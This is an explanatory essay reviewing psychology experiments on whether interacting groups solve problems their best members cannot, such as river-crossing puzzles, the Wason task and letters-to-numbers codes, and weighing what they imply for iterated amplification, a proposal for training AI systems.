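# Do groups of people solve problems that their best members cannot? The evidence

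## What it means for a group to beat its best member

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals at problem solving since at least the 1930s. In the usual experiment, some participants work on a puzzle or a test together and others work on it alone. People who share a task and can communicate form an interacting group. A nominal group consists of the same number of people working separately, and the experimenter considers their results together afterwards. Because the two groups are the same size, a difference between them should come from the interaction.

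Whether groups outperform individuals depends heavily on which individual they are compared with. Weak synergy means that an interacting group does better than the average member, or a randomly drawn member, of a nominal group, whose members work alone. Strong synergy means that it does better than the best member. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) ran 20 tasks with 1,231 people and found weak synergy in 93% of their group conditions but strong synergy in only 26%.

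A more ambitious claim is that a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. A group can beat its best member's total score without solving any such problem, as some simple arithmetic will show. The distinction matters because at least one proposal for training AI systems relies on the more ambitious claim.

### Iterated amplification

Developers often train an AI model by having people demonstrate a task or grade the model's attempts at it. Neither method works when the task is too complicated for a person to perform or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for such cases. A person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model. The person asks one copy a subquestion, reads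 the answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. The model then trains on the person's final answers so that it learns to answer such questions without help. Copies of the improved model assist the person in the next round.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the recursion as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the person working with many copies of that model, and Distil is the training that turns this slow partnership into one fast model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the method imitative amplification when the training is plain imitation. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only the easy answers. The person can then use those answers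 to work out slightly harder ones, the model learns those, and the process repeats. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the idealised form on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a person who can ask subquestions of copies of themselves, who can in turn ask further copies.

This process uses no outside score. How the person splits the question and recombines the parts entirely determines what counts as a good answer, so any gain in ability has to come from dividing the work. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, divides this into two assumptions, that a person given a piece of the task can identify smaller components of it, and that a person can do very small instances of the task directly.

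The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program in place of a person, so they did not test either half on people. The program worked on five algorithmic exercises, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. They argue by analogy instead, pointing out that human organisations often outperform individual humans by a wide margin.

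So the evidence on human groups is relevant here, though the analogy is imperfect. Copies of a model have some advantages over a committee, since they have no careers to protect and can work one after another instead of having to meet. But copies all know the same things, unlike the members of most human teams. Researchers have since tried splitting problems among people directly, and they disagree about how far amplification could go.

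### Three readings of the premise

The claim that a group can do what one person cannot has at least three meanings, and readers often take an experiment that supports one of them as evidence for another.

Beating the best member may mean reaching a higher score in the same time. This is the measure that matters to someone who has one evening to plan a flood response and doesn't much care how many people work on it. A group can do this without synergy in any interesting sense. Three people who split a stack of exam papers will finish in about a third of the time, even if they never speak to each other.

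Beating the best member may mean achieving more per hour of labour, which is what an employer paying wages would want to know. A group can score more per minute on the clock and still score less per minute of labour. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had people assign students to dormitory rooms under constraints, and defined efficiency as the score divided by the time on the clock. By that measure, groups of three beat even the most efficient individual on complex versions of the task. But a group of three uses three minutes of labour for every minute on the clock. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a group scores 90 in four minutes and one person scores 85 in eight. The group earns 22.5 points per minute on the clock, against the individual's 10.6. Per minute of labour, the group earns 7.5 and the individual still earns 10.6.

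A group can also beat its best member by solving a problem that no member could solve alone, even with ample time. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) sketched how this could happen. If a problem has two stages, and one person can do only the first while another can do only the second, the pair solves a problem that neither would have solved alone. More time would not have helped either person if each lacked an idea needed for the other stage.

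A single round of iterated amplification only requires a person with several helpers to outdo one helper working alone. The group doesn't have to use labour efficiently. Christiano and colleagues say that the collaboration only has to help "*at all*", and that ten agents who together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. The group doesn't have to be faster either, since the copies can run in sequence. The whole scheme requires much more, because the rounds must keep improving the model until it can handle tasks beyond any person. Armstrong's post lists this as a separate assumption, that at least some human experts can keep applying amplification to reach arbitrarily high ability. This assumption is close to the claim that a group can solve problems none of its members could.

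"Ample time" needs a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) includes replies from Christiano, who agrees that amplification does no better than letting one person think for arbitrarily long. He does not consider this a strong objection, because he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simple model in which the person starts with one day of thinking time and each round doubles it. After 13 rounds, that makes 8,192 days, or about 22 years. On this view, amplification depends on many short stretches of work, done by workers who each see little of the whole, adding up to what one mind could do in decades. A group that solved a problem no member could solve in a working life would be strong evidence that this is possible, but a group that only finished sooner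 than a member who would have solved the problem the same day would be weak evidence.

### Five benchmarks

The least demanding test compares the group with the average member. The experimenter uses either the mean of the individual scores or the score of one person drawn at random from the nominal group, which averages to the same value over many draws.

The best member is harder to define, because someone has to decide who that is. One way is to choose the person with the best earlier scores. Almaatouq and colleagues had 1,200 people do five room-assignment tasks alone, and later compared interacting groups with the member of a nominal group who had the best earlier score. This imitates a manager who gives the job to the person with the best record. The other way is to take the highest individual score after the task is done. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform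 Better than All of Us Together*, had students rank twelve objects by their usefulness after a plane crash in the far north, first alone and then in groups. They measured strong synergy by subtracting the best individual score in each group from the group's score.

A stricter benchmark scores the nominal group item by item, giving it credit for each item that at least one member got right. An interacting group would get the same score under "truth wins", the rule that a group solves a problem whenever at least one member does.

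Finally, there is the pooled output of people working separately, combined by a rule that requires neither discussion nor an answer key. The rule might be to take the majority choice in a vote, the average of a set of estimates, or everyone's ideas with duplicates removed.

### A worked example

If three people each solve 40% of the items on a test, and their successes are independent, all three fail a given item with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. At least one of them therefore solves it with probability 78.4%. For n people who each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

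If the three work together and score 70%, they beat each member's solo score by 30 percentage points, which is strong synergy. But they still fall short of the 78.4% of items that at least one of them would have answered correctly working alone. They could therefore score 70% without solving a single item that all three would have missed.

Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported in 1989 that student teams nearly always beat their best member's total score on course examinations. They interpreted this as an assembly bonus, an older term for a group result better than any member or combination of members could achieve working separately. Tindale, Larson and colleagues objected in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance* (1992) that groups and members should be compared item by item. Compared that way, the groups fell short of "truth wins", the standard by which a group gets an item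 right whenever at least one member does.

The 78.4% figure assumes that somebody can pick out the right answers, which takes an answer key. Without one, the experimenter could accept any answer that at least two of the three members agree on, but at least two are right on only 35.2% of the items, which is worse than one person alone. A group that scores 70% looks impressive by comparison. It must have gone with the member who had the answer on most of the items where only one did. Which comparison is fair depends on whether answers to the problem can be checked. People could work apart on a proof or a computer program and submit everything they have to a checker, but they couldn't do this with a transit plan.

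Applying the formula to a whole test also assumes that all the items are equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy and each person solves 70% of them, while half are hard and each person solves 10%. Every individual still averages 40%, but the chance that at least one of the three solves an item is 97.3% for easy items and 27.1% for hard ones, which averages 62.2%. The group at 70% would then be ahead of its members' combined right answers. An experimenter who knows only the average scores can't tell these two situations apart, so the comparison requires a record of who solved which item.

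Lorge and Solomon, who devised the formula, avoided the difficulty by applying it to one problem at a time. They re-examined an experiment by Shaw from about twenty years earlier, which social scientists often cited as proof that groups are superior. On a river-crossing puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals (14%) had succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 groups of four (60%). If each person has a 14% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of four will include at least one solver 46% of the time. With only five groups, the difference between 46% and 60% could easily be due to chance. Hoppe later made the general point in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* that a group may have the better chance simply because it has more members.

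In the same experiment, none of the 21 individuals solved a second puzzle, but 3 of the 5 groups did. The formula then predicts no group successes, so Lorge and Solomon rejected it for that puzzle. However, 21 failures are weak evidence that no individual could solve it. If 5% of people could, a sample of 21 would contain no solver about a third of the time. The formula would then predict that about 19% of groups of four succeed. Three successes in five would still be surprising, but much less so than if the predicted rate were zero.

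### Luck and the best member

If three equally able people take a ten-item test on which each solves four items on average, their scores will still differ on any given day, and the highest of the three will average about 5.3. The top scorer's lead is due to chance, and that person would average four on a second test, like the other two.

The benchmarks for these three equals come out as follows.

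| Benchmark | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Average member | 4.0 |
| Best member, picked from an earlier test | 4.0 |
| Best member, picked from the same test | 5.3 |
| Pooled by agreement of at least two | 3.5 |
| Best answer on each item | 7.8 |

A group that averages 5 on this test shows strong synergy if the experimenter picked the best member before the test, but not if the experimenter picked the top scorer afterwards. The difference comes entirely from luck, and it shrinks relative to the score as the test gets longer. On a hundred items, the top scorer of three equally able members averages about 44, when each member's expected score is 40.

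When people really do differ in ability, picking the best member beforehand sets the bar too low. Suppose one of the three solves 60% of the items and the other two still solve 40%. An earlier test of ten items identifies the strongest member only about 71% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The person picked this way averages 5.4 on the next test, while the truly best member would average 6. The highest score on that next test averages about 6.4, so using it as the bar sets it too high. Neither error is small when the tests are this short.

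In the first experiment by Meslec and colleagues, the 48 groups scored on average 0.21 points below their members' mean and 5.50 points below their best member. Each student had done only one ranking, so some of the gap to the best member must be luck, though the data don't show how much. Luck of this kind doesn't explain why the groups failed to beat the average. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* reports a 2006 experiment in which groups of three to five beat the best of an equal number of individuals. Luck makes that result more convincing, because it inflates the best individual's score and the groups still beat it.

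### Which benchmark each reading needs

When the claim is that a group scores higher in the same time, the natural comparison is with the best member, picked beforehand and ideally by a long earlier test, because an organisation must choose between convening the group and giving the job to the person with the best record. Beating the average member is enough only if nobody can tell who is good.

To test whether a group produces more per hour of labour, we should compare it with the pooled output of the same number of people working separately for the same time (a nominal group), or with one person given all of the group's hours, not with a single selected member. Almaatouq and colleagues note that nominal groups adjust for the labour hours available to a group, which is true as long as everyone's work counts. If the experimenter uses one member's result to represent a nominal group of three,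 the comparison leaves out two thirds of the labour. This hardly matters for one round of amplification, where labour is allowed to be wasteful.

Testing whether a group solved what no member could requires an item-by-item record, because total scores can mislead in either direction. Working apart on a hundred items, the three people in the example would solve about 78 between them. A group score of 70 might consist of 70 of those 78, or of 62 of them and 8 of the 22 that everyone had missed. In the second case, the group solved items that no member had solved alone, even though its total is lower than their combined total.

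Even those 8 items would not settle the question, because all three people missed the 22 items on a single attempt, partly through bad luck. If a second attempt were as good as the first, the same people, still working apart, would between them solve 78.4% of the 22, or about 17. People who are stuck tend to stay stuck, so the true number would probably be lower, but it would seldom be zero. To test the claim, an experiment has to let the individuals keep trying until more time stops helping them, and then count how many of the remaining items the group can solve.

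## One member finds the answer and the others recognise it

A group can do better than most of its members when one member works out the answer and explains it, and the others check the explanation and accept it. Nobody has to think better in the group than they would alone, as long as one person can solve the problem and the others can tell that the solution is right.

### Shaw's puzzles

In 1932 Marjorie Shaw published the experiment that Lorge and Solomon later re-examined. Twenty students from a social psychology class worked in five single-sex groups of four, and the other 21 worked alone. Everybody tried the same three puzzles in the same order. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. In the second, three missionaries and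 three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two. Only one of the cannibals can row, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of three discs from one place to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one.

Across the three puzzles, groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53%) and individuals in 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw credited the interaction within the groups. Lorge and Solomon's simpler explanation, that a group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone, fits the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi but not the missionaries and cannibals. Two of the 21 individuals solved the Tower, so about 33% of groups of four should contain a solver, and two of the five groups (40%) succeeded.

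The combined figures count each group three times, and three attempts by one group carry less information than single attempts by three separate groups. The figures therefore look more impressive than they should, and a statistical test on them probably overstates the significance of the result. Lorge and Solomon argued that such a test is conservative.

Two of Shaw's five groups solved all three puzzles, one solved two, and two solved none. None of the 21 individuals solved more than one. If one able member had solved the puzzles for each successful group, we would expect a few of the people working alone to have solved two or three as well. Lorge and Solomon offered two explanations. Groups may have learned more from one puzzle to the next than individuals did, or different members may have supplied different stages of a solution. They showed that the second explanation could produce Shaw's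 results. If 15% of people can do both stages of the husbands puzzle, 15% only the first and 15% only the second, then 61% of groups of four would solve it, close to the 60% that did. But they chose those percentages to match the result, so the fit is not evidence that this happened.

Shaw also recorded wrong moves. On the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and none of the five groups did. Group members may have caught each other's mistakes, or they may only have had to listen to a member who would have started correctly alone. If 8 in 21 people start correctly, all five groups would include at least one such person 45% of the time.

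### Three rules for reaching a group answer

Lorge and Solomon assumed that a majority who could not solve these puzzles would not stop a minority who could. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied group problem solving for decades, tested assumptions of this kind with decision schemes, which are rules for working out a group's answer from what each member thought before the discussion. For the group to be correct, "truth wins" requires at least one member to have the answer already, "truth-supported wins" requires at least two, and "majority wins" requires more than half the group.

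The three rules lead to very different success rates. For a group of five whose members succeed independently, they are as follows.

| Rule | Each member solves 40% of problems | Each member solves 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 92% | 41% |
| Truth-supported wins | 66% | 8% |
| Majority wins | 32% | 1% |

On hard problems, a group's success depends almost entirely on whether it adopts the right answer when only one member has it. Under truth wins, a group of five is four times as likely to succeed as one person, but under either of the other rules it is less likely to succeed than one person. An experimenter can tell the rules apart by having everyone answer alone first and then looking at the groups in which exactly one member was right.

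According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of university lecture notes, a member with the right answer usually needs a second member's support, except on insight puzzles, where one correct member is enough. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four people working alone tried to work out a rule. The groups found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, which is roughly what we would expect if a correct member needed support. But they were as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules. This makes sense, because a lone member can more easily prove a rule wrong than right. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, while any number of fitting examples leaves other rules possible.

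### When a correct answer can be shown to be correct

Laughlin used the word demonstrability for the degree to which a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. With Alan Ellis, in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (1986), he gave four conditions for it:

- The members agree on a system of concepts for judging answers, such as arithmetic or the rules of a language.
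- They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Arithmetic problems usually meet all four, but many other questions meet them only in part. *How Much Group is Necessary?* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) gives the example of guessing New York City's population. Anyone can explain why it isn't 200 million, since the whole United States has about 320 million people. It is much harder to explain why 7 million would be a better guess than 6 million.

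The conditions also require the other members to be able to recognise a correct solution. A proof is no use to a group if only its author can follow it. The mechanism therefore works best when a problem is hard to solve but its solution is easy to check, and it stops working when checking takes the same rare ability as solving.

### The Wason selection task

Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, is a puzzle of this kind. The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces might be A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant then has to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

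Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Few people see this on their own, but someone who does can explain it in a sentence or two, and the listener can check it by imagining a vowel on the back of the 7.

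David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to college students, some alone and others in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 70% of the groups that discussed the task from the start and 80% of the groups whose members first answered alone and then discussed it. Later experiments found smaller but still large gaps. In one, 9% of individuals and 50% of groups got it right, and in another, 20% and 63% did.

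*Reasoning as a social competence* uses Moshman and Geil's experiment to illustrate the claim that groups sometimes do better than any of their members. The experiment shows this only if some groups succeeded although no member began with the right answer. At a solo rate of 9%, only about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would contain a solver, so perhaps half of the successful groups had none. This estimate is sensitive to the solo rate. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) puts the rate for such students at 10% to 20%. At 20%, between 67% and 74% of the groups would contain a solver, and nearly all of the successes could be explained by one member finding the answer and the others recognising it.

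People may not need to cooperate to get this benefit. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which the participants competed. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group discussion, and they carried some of what they learned over to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. If they are right, people can pick up a correct answer by seeing which answers earn money, as well as by hearing a good explanation.

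### Arguments or confidence?

People who have the right answer are often more confident than people who don't, so a group that adopts a correct member's answer might be following whoever sounds most certain. If so, the group would go wrong whenever that person is mistaken.

Some earlier experiments suggest that a group may miss the right answer even when one member has it. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong, although in some of those pairs the other partner may have been wrong too. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone had the right answer, but were unsure of it, tended not to speak up.

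Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of an argument from that of its speaker's confidence by having people read arguments in print. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems for which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After each answer, the student read an argument that an earlier participant had given, with no tone of voice or words such as "obviously" to signal confidence. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). None switched in the 35 cases where a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one.

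The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that this cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39% switched after reading one argument for the right answer. People who had been very sure of their answer switched about as often as people who had been less sure (42% and 36%).

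A reader might switch answers because an argument sounds clever, without understanding it. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer to this version is undetermined, so the old argument for "yes" no longer works. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. In the main experiment, 62 of the 65 people who switched could give a correct justification afterwards.

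A single printed argument still left more than half the people unconvinced, but face-to-face discussion was more persuasive. In the third experiment, students at the University of Neuchâtel worked on the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 22 groups in the analysis, 11 had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all 11 ended with the right answer. In five of them, only one member had solved it and persuaded the others, who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had not solved it alone.

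This record is perfect partly because Trouche and colleagues excluded another group that contained a solver but settled on the wrong answer. Its members understood the logic but argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since people can be widowed or in a civil union. Counting the group as a failure would make the record 11 out of 12. The group rejected a premise of the solver's sound argument, which shows how a demonstration can fail when people don't share the concepts it depends on.

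The fourth experiment found a more serious exception. French schoolchildren of about ten or eleven solved three arithmetic problems, first alone and then in groups of four or five. On a problem about birds flying round a mountain, all six groups with a solver (a child who had got the answer alone) were right. In another problem, a girl's favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right, and the children had to say how many books are on the shelf. The answer is 76, because adding the two positions counts her favourite twice. Eight of the nine groups with a solver got this right. But on a problem about a stamp collector, only 8 of the 13 groups with a solver did.

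The collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10. They reason that the collector made €10 on the first sale and then lost it by paying €80 for a stamp that had just sold for €70. The children who got €20 had added and subtracted correctly, but correct arithmetic doesn't explain what is wrong with the other argument. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this is why these children often failed to persuade their groups. A correct member may need to refute the tempting answer as well as prove the right one. In 1967, Johnson and Torcivia found the same weakness in pairs of adults, using a version of the problem about a horse trader.

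Discussion can lead more people to the wrong answer when nobody has the concepts to understand the right one. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, and more of them had the wrong answer after discussing it than before. Trouche and colleagues point out that the children with the wrong answer may have had better reasons for it than the others had for the right one.

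These experiments show that people can follow an argument and set aside how confident its author is, but not that they usually do. Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which people who answer correctly almost always understand why, and they checked the participants' justifications, so the near-perfect results apply only to the clearest problems. In a multiple-choice test, some people are right by luck and can't explain their answer, which could account for some of the cases in which people followed the more confident person.

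### Classroom teams that outscored their best member

The most striking result in favour of groups comes from course examinations that Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported in 1989. They followed 222 student teams of three to eight members that worked together over a whole course. The students took each test alone and then again as a team, with their grades at stake. Of the teams, 97% scored higher than their best member.

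This could still come from recognising a member's right answer on each item, because the person who does best overall doesn't know everything the others know. Suppose three students take a seven-item test, and a tick marks each item a student gets right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 4 |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | 3 |
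| Cleo | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 4 |
| At least two right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 5 |
| At least one right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 6 |

If the team recognises every right answer that a member brings, it scores 6, two more than either Ana or Cleo. If it adopts only the answers that two members share, it still scores 5. Either way, the team outscores its best member on the test, but it solves only items that at least one member had already solved, and it misses item 7, which all three missed.

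The effect grows with the size of the team. If six students each know 75% of the items on a twenty-item test, independently of one another, the highest scorer will average about 87%. At least three of the six will have the right answer on 96% of the items. If the wrong answers are spread among the other options, a team that votes without discussion will usually beat its best member. Real classmates tend to miss the same questions, so their advantage would be smaller. Still, we should expect ordinary pooling to produce a high rate of teams outscoring their best member.

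Michaelsen and colleagues had also claimed an assembly bonus. According to the summary of Tindale and colleagues' exchange, Tindale and Larson tested that claim by running computer simulations based on the published results and adding some new data from similar conditions. They concluded that the teams had very probably not achieved a bonus, and that they had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups.

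Michaelsen, Watson, Schwartzkopf and Black replied that Tindale and Larson had applied the simulation incorrectly, that their new data were too limited to rely on, and that they had exaggerated how well newly formed laboratory groups do. Tindale and Larson restated their position in a rebuttal. The criticisms of the simulation and the data might be right, but establishing a bonus would still take an item-by-item comparison.

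The 97% figure is also not typical of all classrooms. *To be or not to be part of a team* describes studies in which a sizable number of students scored higher alone than the teams they later joined. Those teams did not make full use of what these students knew.

### The ceiling on a single problem

Teams can outscore their best member on a test because different members solve different items. This advantage disappears on a single problem. Under "truth wins", a group solves a problem if and only if at least one member could solve it alone. Adding people makes it more likely that the group includes such a member.

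The group may still be useful when nobody knows beforehand which member can solve the problem. A manager with a hard problem and twenty employees can have them discuss it and learn from their arguments who has the answer. But the manager is then paying twenty people to find one who can solve it, and the meeting won't help if none of them can.

Stern and colleagues add that when answers are easy to demonstrate, the most capable member often determines the group's result. The less capable members can improve without raising that result, since they are unlikely to add anything the strongest member lacks. The strongest member also has nobody better in the group to learn from.

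The other members do learn, however. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment with university students, 22% solved the first puzzle alone, and after the discussion 39% solved two new puzzles alone, one of which had the opposite answer. Of the schoolchildren who had come across the right answer in their groups, 44% to 63% later solved a similar problem alone, depending on the problem. Children who had heard the experimenter explain the solution did about as well (55% to 57%). Discussion can therefore bring many members close to the level of the best one, which is valuable in a school even though it doesn't take the group beyond that level.

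In the experiment at Neuchâtel, 3 of the 11 groups without a solver still found the right answer, as did 9 of 37 such groups across the children's three problems. Some may have succeeded just by thinking about the problem a second time, which a person could also do alone. Trouche and colleagues had no comparison group of people who tried again by themselves, so we can't tell how many did. In groups that succeeded because of the discussion, someone must have contributed something short of a complete answer.

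## Building on one another's partial solutions

Lorge and Solomon's two-stage problems are the simplest case in which members contribute different parts of an answer. On a longer problem, one person might suggest a first step, another might notice a mistake in it, and a third might know how to continue where the first got stuck.

LiCalzi and Surucu (2012), in *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, quote the physicist Richard Feynman on how he became known for solving integrals. When people at MIT or Princeton couldn't solve one with standard methods, Feynman would try a technique that universities seldom taught, and it often worked. He could help them without being better at integrals in general, as long as he got stuck on different ones.

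### The letters-to-numbers task

The best laboratory evidence for this mechanism comes from a code-breaking puzzle that Laughlin, Bonner and Miner introduced in 2002. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the solvers propose an equation in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer, also in letters. The solvers then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They try to work out all ten letters in as few trials as possible.

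Suppose that D is 7, H is 9, E is 1 and J is 6. A group asks for D + H, which is 16, so the experimenter answers "EJ". One member points out that E must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Another wants to use the group's guess to check this, but a third objects that they already know it. They guess instead that H is 9, and the experimenter confirms it. Somebody then works out that D is one more than J, because D + 9 equals 10 + J. After one trial, the group knows two letters and how two others are related, and three people have contributed.

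In 2002 Laughlin and colleagues found that groups did better than the best individuals. The follow-up experiment in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* varied group size. Groups of three, four and five beat the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations. They also needed fewer trials than pairs, but did not differ from one another. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American. Laughlin's team concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind, though The Psychologist quotes them calling for research on whether the same holds for other tasks.

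In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found the same pattern with 90 psychology students in Chicago. They randomly assigned the students to work alone, in pairs or in threes, and gave everyone the same code to solve within ten trials. Anyone who didn't solve it received a score of 11. Wiley and Jensen formed nominal groups from individuals who had taken part one after another, and picked each group's best member using the same scores they were comparing.

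| | Alone | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals or groups | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Average trials needed | 9.67 | 8.87 | 6.70 |
| Average for the best of as many individuals | – | 8.87 | 8.50 |
| Repeated equations per individual or group | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The groups of three needed 1.8 fewer trials than the best of three individuals, a statistically significant difference even with only ten groups. The group members were not unusually able, since about 47% of them could solve an algebra problem about two trains, compared with 57% of the people who worked alone.

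However, the groups used more than twice as much labour as the best individual, since three people working through 6.7 trials make about 20 person-trials.

Anyone working alone could break the code in at most 45 trials by ignoring the equations and testing one guess per trial, since the first letter takes at most nine guesses, the second eight, and so on. These experiments therefore show strong synergy when trials are limited, but they don't show that groups can solve problems that none of their members could.

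### New ideas, or better memory and checking?

A group could need fewer trials even if each member has only the ideas they would have had alone. In an invented example, cracking the code takes four good ideas in sequence, and each person has a 40% chance of thinking of the next one on each trial. A person working alone needs ten trials on average. If three people work separately, the quickest needs about 7.0. If they work together and apply "truth wins" at each step, using a good idea whenever any of them has one, they have a 78.4% chance of progress on each trial and need only about 5.1. The group beats its best member because a different person can think of the next idea at each step.

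The same arithmetic explains why adding more people makes little difference. Five people would need about 4.3 trials, only 0.8 fewer than three people, and an experiment could easily miss a gain that small. The arithmetic also suggests that groups should help most on hard problems. If each person had a 90% chance of the next idea, three people would need 4.0 trials, compared with 4.4 for one person. If each had a 10% chance, three would need about 15, compared with 40 for one. In two experiments from 2004, one using twenty questions and the other a form of brainstorming, groups were superior only when the task was too hard for one person to manage.

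But pairs did worse than this arithmetic predicts. Two people pooling their ideas should need about 6.3 trials, against 7.9 for the quicker of two working apart, yet the pairs in Chicago did no better than the best of two. Something must have stopped them from using each other's good ideas. Wiley and Jensen mention an earlier study in which pairs of students often passively accepted each other's statements. They suggest that a third person makes people argue for their views, because the group can then split into a majority and a minority.

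Their data on mathematical skill suggest the same thing. Pairs in which only one member had solved the train problem did no better than pairs in which neither had, while groups of three with one such member did better. But only four groups of three had exactly one skilled member, so this is weak evidence at most.

Better memory is unlikely to explain much of groups' advantage. Wiley and Jensen had everybody write down the equations, guesses and feedback, so a person working alone could look up earlier trials. But holding several deductions in mind at once is still hard, and a group may find that easier.

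Checking explains part of the groups' advantage. Some equations are redundant, because someone who knows that A + B = F, for example, learns nothing by asking for F − B. People working alone asked for 1.1 redundant equations on average, and groups of three asked for 0.4. Each one wastes at most one trial, so this difference can explain at most about 0.7 of the three-trial gap between the groups and the average individual.

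Wiley and Jensen also cite, as evidence of better reasoning, the number of letters that could be worked out per trial, which was 1.64 for groups of three and 1.18 for the best individuals. But anyone who cracks the code must identify ten letters, and ten letters in 8.5 trials is 1.18 per trial. The measure is therefore mostly another way of counting trials, and doesn't show how the groups needed fewer. The more complex equations in Laughlin's 2006 experiment are better evidence, because a longer equation can provide more information and somebody has to think of it. In Chicago the groups of three also used slightly longer equations (2.38 letters on average, against 2.10 for individuals), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

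A group might also come to see the problem differently. Wiley and Jensen cite a 1995 study of pairs by Schwartz to suggest that people who work together may represent a problem more abstractly than one person does. A person who has to explain to a partner why E is 1 may state a rule about all two-digit sums that both can then use for the rest of the puzzle. The rule is a new insight if neither would have thought of it alone. Stern and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had worked on mathematical problems in a group later solved related problems better than people who had worked alone, but the group members may only have learned a method that one of them already knew.

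Whichever explanation is right, the experimenter gives groups accurate feedback after every trial of the puzzle, an advantage that many tasks don't offer. In the plane-crash exercise, Meslec and colleagues told some groups to identify their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking. These groups still scored an average of 6.2 points below their best member. Groups that inferred a similar rule after reading how ants follow the most successful forager scored 3.7 points below. Nobody could tell the groups during the discussion whether moving an item up the list made the ranking better or worse. Without such feedback, a group that tries to build on a good partial answer can easily make it worse.

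### Searchers on a ring

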